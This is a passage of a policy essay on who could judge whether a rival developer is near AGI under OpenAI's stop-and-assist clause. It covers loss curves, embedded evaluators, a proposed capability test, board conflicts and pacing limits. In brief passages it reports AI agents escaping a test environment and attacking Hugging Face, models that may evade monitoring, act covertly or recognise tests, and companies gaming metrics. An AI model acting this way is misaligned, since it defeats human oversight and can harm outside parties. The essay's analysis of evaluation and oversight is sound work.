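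On the same day another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people often overestimate how much computing power the company uses for training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and many took far fewer. A judge who based forecasts on chips and overestimated the computing used in a rival's largest training run fivefold would miss that the rival could attempt a run five times as large with the chips it already had. When effective computing power grows ninefold a year, a fivefold increase equals almost nine months of progress.

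But even these figures wouldn't settle whether Anthropic meets the trigger. Each company measures log-perplexity on its own text and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A score of 0.75 at Anthropic might be better or worse than 0.75 at OpenAI. Both curves also leave out reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical log-perplexity while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

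A neutral tester could make the heights more comparable by running every company's pretrained models on the same recent text and correcting for differences in how they split it into tokens. Ivanov did roughly this for open models. But the companies would still have trained on different data. For that reason, Patel and Han (2026) refused to compare models on one fixed text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, and instead tested what the models could do.

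A company might also try to influence the result once something important depended on it. Kaplan warns that developers can change the result by altering how they train the model or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite log-perplexity, however capable it is. Under the stop-and-assist clause, a rival that wanted OpenAI's staff and computers would have a reason to look closer to AGI than it was, perhaps by training on text that resembled the test. A rival worried about regulation would have a reason to look further from AGI than it was.

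No value of log-perplexity marks the point at which a model becomes AGI. If an Anthropic model reached 0.70 on OpenAI's test next summer, a judge would learn that Anthropic's pretraining was about as good as OpenAI had hoped to make its own, but would still have to guess how much of the world's paid work the model could do.

Anthropic now plans to track several measures together and to share data with OpenAI and other developers. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The research speedup would help a judge far more than log-perplexity, because it bears directly on how far a rival could get within two years.

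### Evaluators inside OpenAI

A company that publishes its own figures chooses what to measure and what to leave out. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company and can see non-public material, could check those choices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the final version of a model miss risks that arise earlier, during training or while staff are using it. Anyone judging how close a rival is to AGI has the same problem, since the rival's best model may spend months in internal use before release.

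On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for a secure workplace, settling disputes, discussions with employees and publication. The table shows what each organisation will do, based mostly on Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
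| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Analysing what happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of what it did |
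| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with at least one internal model and its unedited reasoning |

These are independent organisations with real access, and three of them will publish reports that OpenAI can't veto simply because it dislikes the findings. 

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work is essential to the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may then say how the removal affects what readers can check. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

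Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that would be a bigger obstacle for a judge. Transluce controls its own report and takes no payment from OpenAI, but it may not publish any results about internal models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report any requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

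Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot in ways that could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

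A review that METR started before that arrangement shows that even a modest amount of private material can matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

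The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to its safeguards. So the safety review's conclusion depended on a judgment of how capable the models were.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research comes closer to what the clause requires, and METR had much more data for it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time. A rival that had promised to tell OpenAI when it crossed such a threshold might have stayed silent in good faith, even if an inspector with the same records thought it should have reported the crossing.

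### From safety to closeness

METR's team at OpenAI will search one training run for misbehaviour. To judge whether a rival is close enough to AGI to trigger the clause, an inspector would also need the rival's plans, chip orders, unpublished methods and records of how much research AI now does. These are among the secrets that developers guard most closely, and an inspector needs few of them to find out whether a model lies to its users.

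The inspector would also have to be inside a rival such as Anthropic or Google, with that company's consent, and be allowed to tell OpenAI something about what they found. Apollo and Transluce are examining OpenAI, so their reports may instead help a rival judge how close OpenAI is to AGI. Under terms like Transluce's, an inspector at a rival could say nothing about the rival's internal models, which matter most.

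METR has already looked inside several competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered risks from the AI agents they use internally. In a similar assessment of closeness to AGI, the same people could apply the same standard to every company. But METR would have to repeat it, because the findings from a six-week visit would start to go out of date as soon as the visit ended.

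Finally, the inspector would have to estimate the rival's chance of success. A safety reviewer can just report that the evidence for a company's claim is inadequate. If the inspector did the same, OpenAI would still not know whether the rival's chance was above 50%.

### Proving a lead without revealing the method

A rival might accept all this more readily if it could prove its lead without revealing how it got there. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024 and posts online as sjadler, found it very hard to imagine an AI company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible, and wasn't sure that one would yield even to a responsible leader. One reason, he wrote, is that a company can't easily tell that another is far ahead when important information stays private. He suggested that companies look for credible ways to demonstrate a lead without helping others catch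 up, perhaps combined with enforceable commitments to yield if a competitor meets certain conditions.

It makes sense to combine proof from the rival with a binding promise from OpenAI, because a rival has little reason to prove that it qualifies if OpenAI can ignore the proof, and the promise is of little use if no rival can provide that proof.

In mathematics, developers can already show what a model can do without revealing how they trained it. If a model solves a famous problem, a computer can check the proof. But the developer chooses which successes to announce, so a test of closeness to AGI needs to cover ordinary work that the rival didn't select. Adler doesn't specify a procedure, but one might go like this.

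1. OpenAI and the rival sign a contract that names a tester, a pass mark and what OpenAI must do if the rival passes.
2. The tester collects 200 tasks from professionals in a broad sample of occupations, with their finished work and what it cost. Neither company sees the tasks.
3. The rival gives the tester a hash of its best internal model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
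4. The tester takes the tasks to the rival's building. The model works on computers cut off from the internet and from the rival's staff, and the tester checks that its hash matches.
5. Other professionals compare the model's work with the human work without knowing which is which.
6. The tester tells OpenAI whether the rival passed, and nothing else.

The pass mark would have to be well below "most" work, since the clause is supposed to apply before the rival has AGI. Suppose it is 30%, and the model beats the professionals on 70 of the 200 tasks, or 35%. With a sample of that size, the true share could well be from 28% to 42%, so the tester couldn't be confident that it was above 30%. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the uncertainty.

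One test shows only what the model can do today. To show how fast its models are improving, the rival could deposit a new hash every three months and keep the old models. The tester could then give the same tasks to last year's model, using the hash to confirm that it hadn't changed since. If last year's model beat professionals on 15% of tasks and this year's on 35%, a straight line would reach 55% in a year, well inside the window. Forecasters have no trend line for the share of paid work that AI does better than people, and this would provide one, at least for desk work. Progress might still speed up or slow down, and the test would leave out the physical work that the Charter's definition of AGI includes.

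The tester should also count a task only if the model did it at a reasonable cost. sjadler argues that AGI is best understood as a ratio of ability to resources, and that "outperforms humans" in OpenAI's definition seems to imply being more cost-effective. He gives the example of an AI engineer that can do most of human engineers' work but costs 100 to 1,000 times as much. Such a system would be an important warning, but employers wouldn't replace many people with it.

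Either company could easily afford to make 200 long tasks. If 50 cost a little over $1 million, as in the earlier estimate, 200 would cost over $4 million.

Secrecy would be harder to preserve. The model's answers might reveal how it approaches problems, and a competitor could train its own models on them, so the tester would have to destroy them or lock them away. Even the result alone would be valuable to OpenAI. Soviet scientists benefited from knowing that an atomic bomb would work, and OpenAI's researchers might likewise push harder on a difficult approach if they knew that someone had succeeded.

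The rival could also practise for the test. It wouldn't know the exact tasks, but it would know what kind to expect, and it could train a model to do well on those while neglecting everything else. The tester could make this harder by choosing occupations at random on the day of the test. A rival that wanted to hide its progress could refuse the test, so OpenAI couldn't treat the lack of a pass as evidence that no rival was close to AGI.

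The contract may be the hardest part. OpenAI would be agreeing to give up its position based on a tester's judgment, and it would probably want the rival to make the same promise. The contract would be easiest to sign while neither company knew which would pass first. Once one was clearly ahead, the company behind would have a strong reason to dispute the pass mark.

### What full access would leave open

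A judge who could read every document, use every model and question every employee at a rival would know most of what outsiders have to estimate, including the rival's chips, methods and best internal model. Even people who already have that access don't find it easy to judge whether the rival is close to AGI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists limitations of its own analysis. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes. They may also recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to how they act elsewhere. Relevant abilities might also change suddenly as models grow. This is a particular problem for a two-year forecast, because a judge with perfect measurements of today's model could still be wrong about the next one's abilities.

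Asking the rival's staff is of limited help. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that a survey of employees about Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Employees know what a model did for them last week, but they can easily misjudge how much faster it made them, and most see only one part of the company's research.

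More evidence can also leave experts uncertain about how to combine it. In its November assessment, METR reports that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers were both significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. They had spent weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at one company in one month. That is a narrower question than the trigger, which requires a judgment about AGI up to two years ahead.

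Suppose outside evidence suggests a rival has a 25% chance of building AGI within two years, and two inspectors then study the same confidential records. One thinks the records are twice as likely if the rival will succeed as if it will fail, and the other thinks they are four times as likely, which is a small disagreement by the standards of this field. The first would raise the estimate to 40% and the second to 57%, so only the second would conclude that OpenAI has to stop competing.

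## Who could be given the decision

If two inspectors can read the same records and reach opposite verdicts about a rival, it matters who decides. Ideally the judge would know both companies well and gain nothing from either verdict, and OpenAI would have to act on the decision. None of the obvious candidates meets all three conditions.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it stands to gain or lose | Who must obey it |
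|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's management | All of OpenAI's work, little of the rival's | Its own company | OpenAI's staff |
| PBC board | Mostly what management reports | The business it oversees | Management |
| Foundation's board | Much the same, through mostly the same people | A stake in the PBC worth nearly $200 billion | PBC directors, whom it can remove |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's safety work | The same stake, though its duty is only to the mission | The PBC, at least on model releases |
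| The rival | All of its own work | OpenAI's help, or its own secrets | Nobody at OpenAI |
| Agreed expert panel | Whatever the companies agree to show | Depends on the members | The companies, if a contract says so |
| Outside evaluators | Private material at companies that admit them | Future access | Nobody |
| Government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | National and political interests | Companies, within the law |
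| Attorneys General and courts | What they learn from meetings, experts and lawsuits | Political interests, for the Attorneys General | OpenAI, after a court order |

### OpenAI's management and the rival

OpenAI's executives could act fastest, and their support would make any handover much easier. But they would be deciding whether to give up their own company, and some of them have money in its suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, puts Sam Altman's personal stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Those companies could lose a large customer if OpenAI stopped competing.

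A rival knows its own work best, but it has reasons to exaggerate or hide its progress. Anthropic has had another reason to be cautious since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Announcing that it was probably within two years of AGI could make its share price jump, and investors could sue if the claim turned out to be misleading.

A rival is better suited to starting the process than to judging whether it is close to AGI. It could tell OpenAI that it believes it is close and offer to open its records to a third party.

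### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's boards hold most of the legal authority to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The PBC's directors oversee its management. The Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them, and it must approve in writing any merger or sale of the PBC's material assets. Both boards would have to agree to a merger with a rival.

The Foundation's board and the PBC's board have almost the same members. As of October 2026, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, did not also sit on the PBC board. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second director who served only the Foundation. The two would need votes from four directors who also sit on the PBC board to reach a majority of six.

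The overlap has some merit because directors who attend the PBC's meetings hear about its models and plans directly, while a fully separate board might depend on whatever the PBC chose to send it. But if the PBC board decided not to yield, nine of its members would review that decision as directors of the Foundation.

Several directors also have outside interests in OpenAI's success. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Adam D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract, and the chairman, Bret Taylor, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, as Not For Private Gain points out. A judge with such ties to one side would normally step aside, though the ties don't show that these directors would vote dishonestly.

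Even Kolter and Christiano would not be financially neutral, because the Foundation funds its grants from its stake in the PBC. If OpenAI stopped competing, that stake could lose most of its value, leaving the Foundation with much less money for medical research and its other programmes. A director could sincerely believe that those grants serve humanity better than helping a rival would.

The Safety and Security Committee has the clearest duty, since it answers only to the mission, but it may lack the means to judge a rival. Its members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. Nobody outside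 OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The committee may not learn promptly about OpenAI's own models, and it would need a lot more help to follow Anthropic's and Google's.

The Foundation also might not use its power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had pushed back, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. But OpenAI loses far less by delaying a model than it would by abandoning the race.

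### Whether yielding is a safety decision

The restructuring agreements require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues". On other matters, they may balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The directors' answer could therefore depend on whether they classify yielding to a rival as a safety decision or a business decision.

The clause appears under long-term safety in the Charter, which supports calling the decision a safety decision. It would be strange to make a promise for the sake of safety and then treat keeping it as a commercial matter.

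The case against rests on the agreements' description of the Safety and Security Committee's work as overseeing safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Testing a model before release clearly fits that description, but ending a company's main business and lending its computers to a competitor fits less well. A director could argue that nearly every large decision at an AI company affects safety somehow. If all of them counted, the ordinary rules for directors would hardly ever apply.

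The classification changes how sure the directors should be that a rival is close before they yield. Suppose yielding to a rival that really is close would prevent 10 units of harm, and yielding wrongly would do the public 10 units of harm. The directors should then yield when the chance that the rival is close exceeds 50%. If they may also count 20 units of shareholder losses from yielding wrongly, the total harm from that mistake rises to 30 and the threshold rises to 30 ÷ (10 + 30), or 75%. These figures are invented, but shareholder losses could be large at a company that investors valued at $852 billion.

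The directors might also split the decision. The committee can halt model releases, so it could probably stop OpenAI from competing with new products by finding that a race with a close rival made them unsafe to release. But its power is mainly to approve or block what the PBC does, and it isn't clear that it could order the PBC to assist anyone.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the contract that sets out the committee's approval right. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it and to explain what counts as a safety and security decision. It would be better for OpenAI to answer before a particular rival is involved, because directors who classify the matter later will know which answer favors the company.

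### What the Attorneys General could do

If the directors never considered the clause, the Attorneys General of Delaware and California would be the officials best placed to object. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that, under Delaware law, its Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The restructuring agreements give them regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and let them hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. They must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in control of the PBC, a change to its mission or a reduction in the Foundation's special voting rights. But these notices would mostly alert them if OpenAI tried to stop competing by merging. OpenAI doesn't have to notify anyone when it decides to keep competing, or when it makes no decision at all.

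An Attorney General could still ask at a regular meeting whether the board had assessed how close its rivals were to AGI. She could then hire an expert to examine the answer, and sue if it was unsatisfactory. Not For Private Gain's November 2025 update quotes Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

A lawsuit over the forecast itself would be hard to win. Courts are reluctant to overrule directors who considered the evidence in good faith, and a court could hardly be more certain than the experts about whether AGI will arrive within two years. A state would have a stronger case if the directors had no process and had never discussed the question, because it could use meeting records to prove this.

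A lawsuit could also take too long. Elon Musk filed his federal lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2024, and the trial was under way in May 2026, 21 months later. At that speed, a case about the clause would use up almost all of the two years in which the rival was expected to succeed. A court can issue a temporary order much sooner, but it would more readily order OpenAI to pause something than to start helping a competitor.

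The Attorneys General also have their own interests. OpenAI promised California that it would keep its headquarters in the state, and an elected official might be reluctant to see the company wind down its main business there.

### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

OpenAI's directors have discussed merging with a rival at least once. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days The Information and Reuters reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he had declined.

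Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then on the board, later confirmed in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that the two sides had discussed a merger. He testified that he didn't know which side made first contact and that he opposed the idea, while other directors were more supportive. As he understood it, the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic's closeness to AGI played any part in the proposed merger, although merging with a safety-minded rival resembles stopping and assisting. Neither the press reports nor Sutskever's account describes directors estimating Anthropic's chances or invoking the clause. OpenAI's GPT-4 was also generally considered ahead of Anthropic's models at the time. The directors had just removed their chief executive and needed someone to run the company, which is enough to explain the proposal.

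Reuters reported that some researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful advance before the dismissal, but The Verge reported that the board had received no such letter. The supposed advance was OpenAI's own, so it would have been a reason to think that OpenAI, not Anthropic, was close to AGI.

The episode is more useful as evidence about whether staff would obey a board's decision. The board had undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff could do the same if a board told them to help a competitor. Researchers can't be forced to work for a rival, and OpenAI's assistance would be much less useful without them.

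### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The closest precedent for appointing a judge of AGI comes from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the partnership's AGI clause through OpenAI's announcements. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence would not cover AGI, so somebody had to decide when OpenAI had built it.

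OpenAI at first gave its nonprofit board the power to declare AGI, using the Charter's definition. This was a clear risk for Microsoft, because the board could cut it off from OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring AGI, and the definition was so loose that people could easily disagree about whether it had been met.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can measure profits, but the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate them, so someone might still have had to forecast them. Profit is also a poor measure of what AI can do. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 while its models were improving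 faster than ever.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and this process had not changed.

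Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the reason for having a judge. Under their agreement of 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its progress, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Greg Brockman later confirmed this. The panel had existed on paper for six months and apparently never heard a case.

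Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and seven years to work out how to determine whether AGI had been reached. They tried a board, a profit figure and a panel, and then agreed on fixed dates instead. This suggests that companies would rather not let much money depend on a judgment about AGI. It doesn't prove that nobody can make that judgment, since the two companies may have had other reasons to renegotiate.

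Judging a rival would be harder in most respects. The panel would have examined an existing system with its developer's cooperation. Under the stop-and-assist clause, a panel would have to predict a system that doesn't exist yet, and the company building it may not want to cooperate.

The incentives also differ. Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI, and Microsoft had good reason to challenge a premature declaration. Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI stands to lose by declaring that a rival is close, so it may never do so, and no counterpart to Microsoft has a contractual right to complain. If OpenAI appointed a panel like the 2025 one, with power only to verify OpenAI's declarations, the panel might never meet.

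### Panels, evaluators and governments

A panel for the clause would need to meet on fixed dates, or whenever a rival or an outside evaluator asked. Its advantage over a single judge is that individual errors can cancel out. If five experts each had a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But experts who all rely on METR's report about Anthropic would tend to make the same mistake, and the majority would be little more reliable than a single expert. A panel would also need members who understand AI development and don't own shares in the companies, which may rule out many of the best-informed people.

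Evaluators such as METR could supply the panel with facts that no outsider has. Amodei wants every leading developer to admit them, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, and a regulator with legal powers backs the supervisor's findings. Evaluators at AI companies still lack both protections. An evaluator who depends on an invitation may hesitate to announce a conclusion that would cost the host its business.

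A government agency could have both access and authority. Its staff could inspect every developer under the same rules, whether or not rivals trusted one another. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. An agency that tested whether models could automate AI research would already have some of the evidence needed to judge how close a rival was to AGI.

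In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that decisions about the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", though they admitted they didn't yet know how to design it.

Governments aren't neutral either. They buy AI for their armed forces, compete with other countries and may favour one company over another. An agency might be reluctant to find even a careful foreign project "value-aligned". A legislature could give an agency power to stop a dangerous training run, but ordering one company to lend its staff to another would be a much more extreme step.

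Dividing the job may work better than finding one judge who can do all of it. Evaluators could establish the facts at both companies, and a panel could publish a quarterly estimate of the rival's chances of reaching AGI. OpenAI's boards could delegate the decision to the directors who serve only the Foundation, as companies often do when most of a board has a conflict of interest. The Attorneys General could check that those directors had considered the estimate and given reasons. The arrangement would still fail if the rival refused to admit the evaluators, but OpenAI could set up its own part without asking any rival and could start with public evidence.

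### Limits that bind every developer

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders separately proposed that every leading company should have to slow down or stop on reaching any of a set of measurable limits. Developers would agree on the limits, or a government would impose them. This might make much of the decision about rivals unnecessary, because nobody would need to forecast which company was about to build AGI.

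*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that under the pacing principle, a company could not go ahead with training or deploying a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. The government could block public releases and training inside a company.

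Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

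Altman and Brockman's limits on how far AI may surpass people could loosen over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI favours log-perplexity for tracking progress. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

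These proposals need judges too, but the judges' task would be easier. An auditor could check from records whether a company used a new model for research on its twelfth day. A threshold based on capability takes more judgment, though it still concerns a model that exists. Judges wouldn't have to assess a company's place in the race or decide what "before we do" or "value-aligned" means.

Shared limits also suit a close race better. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In a race that close, the clause might apply to several rivals or to none, whereas a shared limit covers them all. Each company also gives up less under a shared limit, because its competitors have to slow down too.

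Staff might also accept it more readily. In July, 1,134 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement written for employees of leading AI companies. akrolsmir (2026) counts 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google in a copy of the signatures. They include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories chose to sign, so they don't represent all staff, and supporting a slower pace for everyone is very different from agreeing to help a competitor win.

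A waiting period would gain less time than its length suggests, because researchers would keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, a 60-day wait would set research back by only 10 days of work at the faster rate, though these delays add up over successive models. The table gives some estimates of the total delay.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
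|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks and 4 weeks to Lifland's two milestones, and 37 days to superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one model's initial training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
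| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to runaway AI self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

The first and fourth rows come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the second from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. That model also badly underestimated AI's recent effect on research. Still, the estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

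The last row describes a different kind of limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. They would then move computing power from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. The disclosures would also give anyone applying the stop-and-assist clause an audited figure for a rival's research computing.

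A limit on log-perplexity would be easier to evade. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that auditors would have to read the training methods and data to catch companies that gamed it. Researchers would also keep discovering better methods that their company wasn't allowed to use, and if it later broke the agreement, or the limit rose, its models could improve very quickly. A rival that looked safely stuck at the limit might be only a few months from AGI. They support the limit anyway, because even a temporary delay gives people more time, but they note that OpenAI's proposal names no adjudicator.

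The case for keeping a judge is that a person can respond to things no threshold anticipated. If a company found a new route to AGI while staying under every limit, a judge who learned of it could act. A judge can also consider whether the leader is careful enough to deserve help, whereas a limit treats careful and careless developers alike until they reach it. Limits also work only on the companies they bind. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

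OpenAI could use both. It could require its directors to consider the clause when a rival reached a shared threshold, so they couldn't avoid the question by never raising it. While every developer waited at that threshold for better safeguards, OpenAI could also start assisting the others by sharing its safety research. That would weaken its competitive position only a little, and OpenAI wouldn't first have to decide who was closest to AGI.
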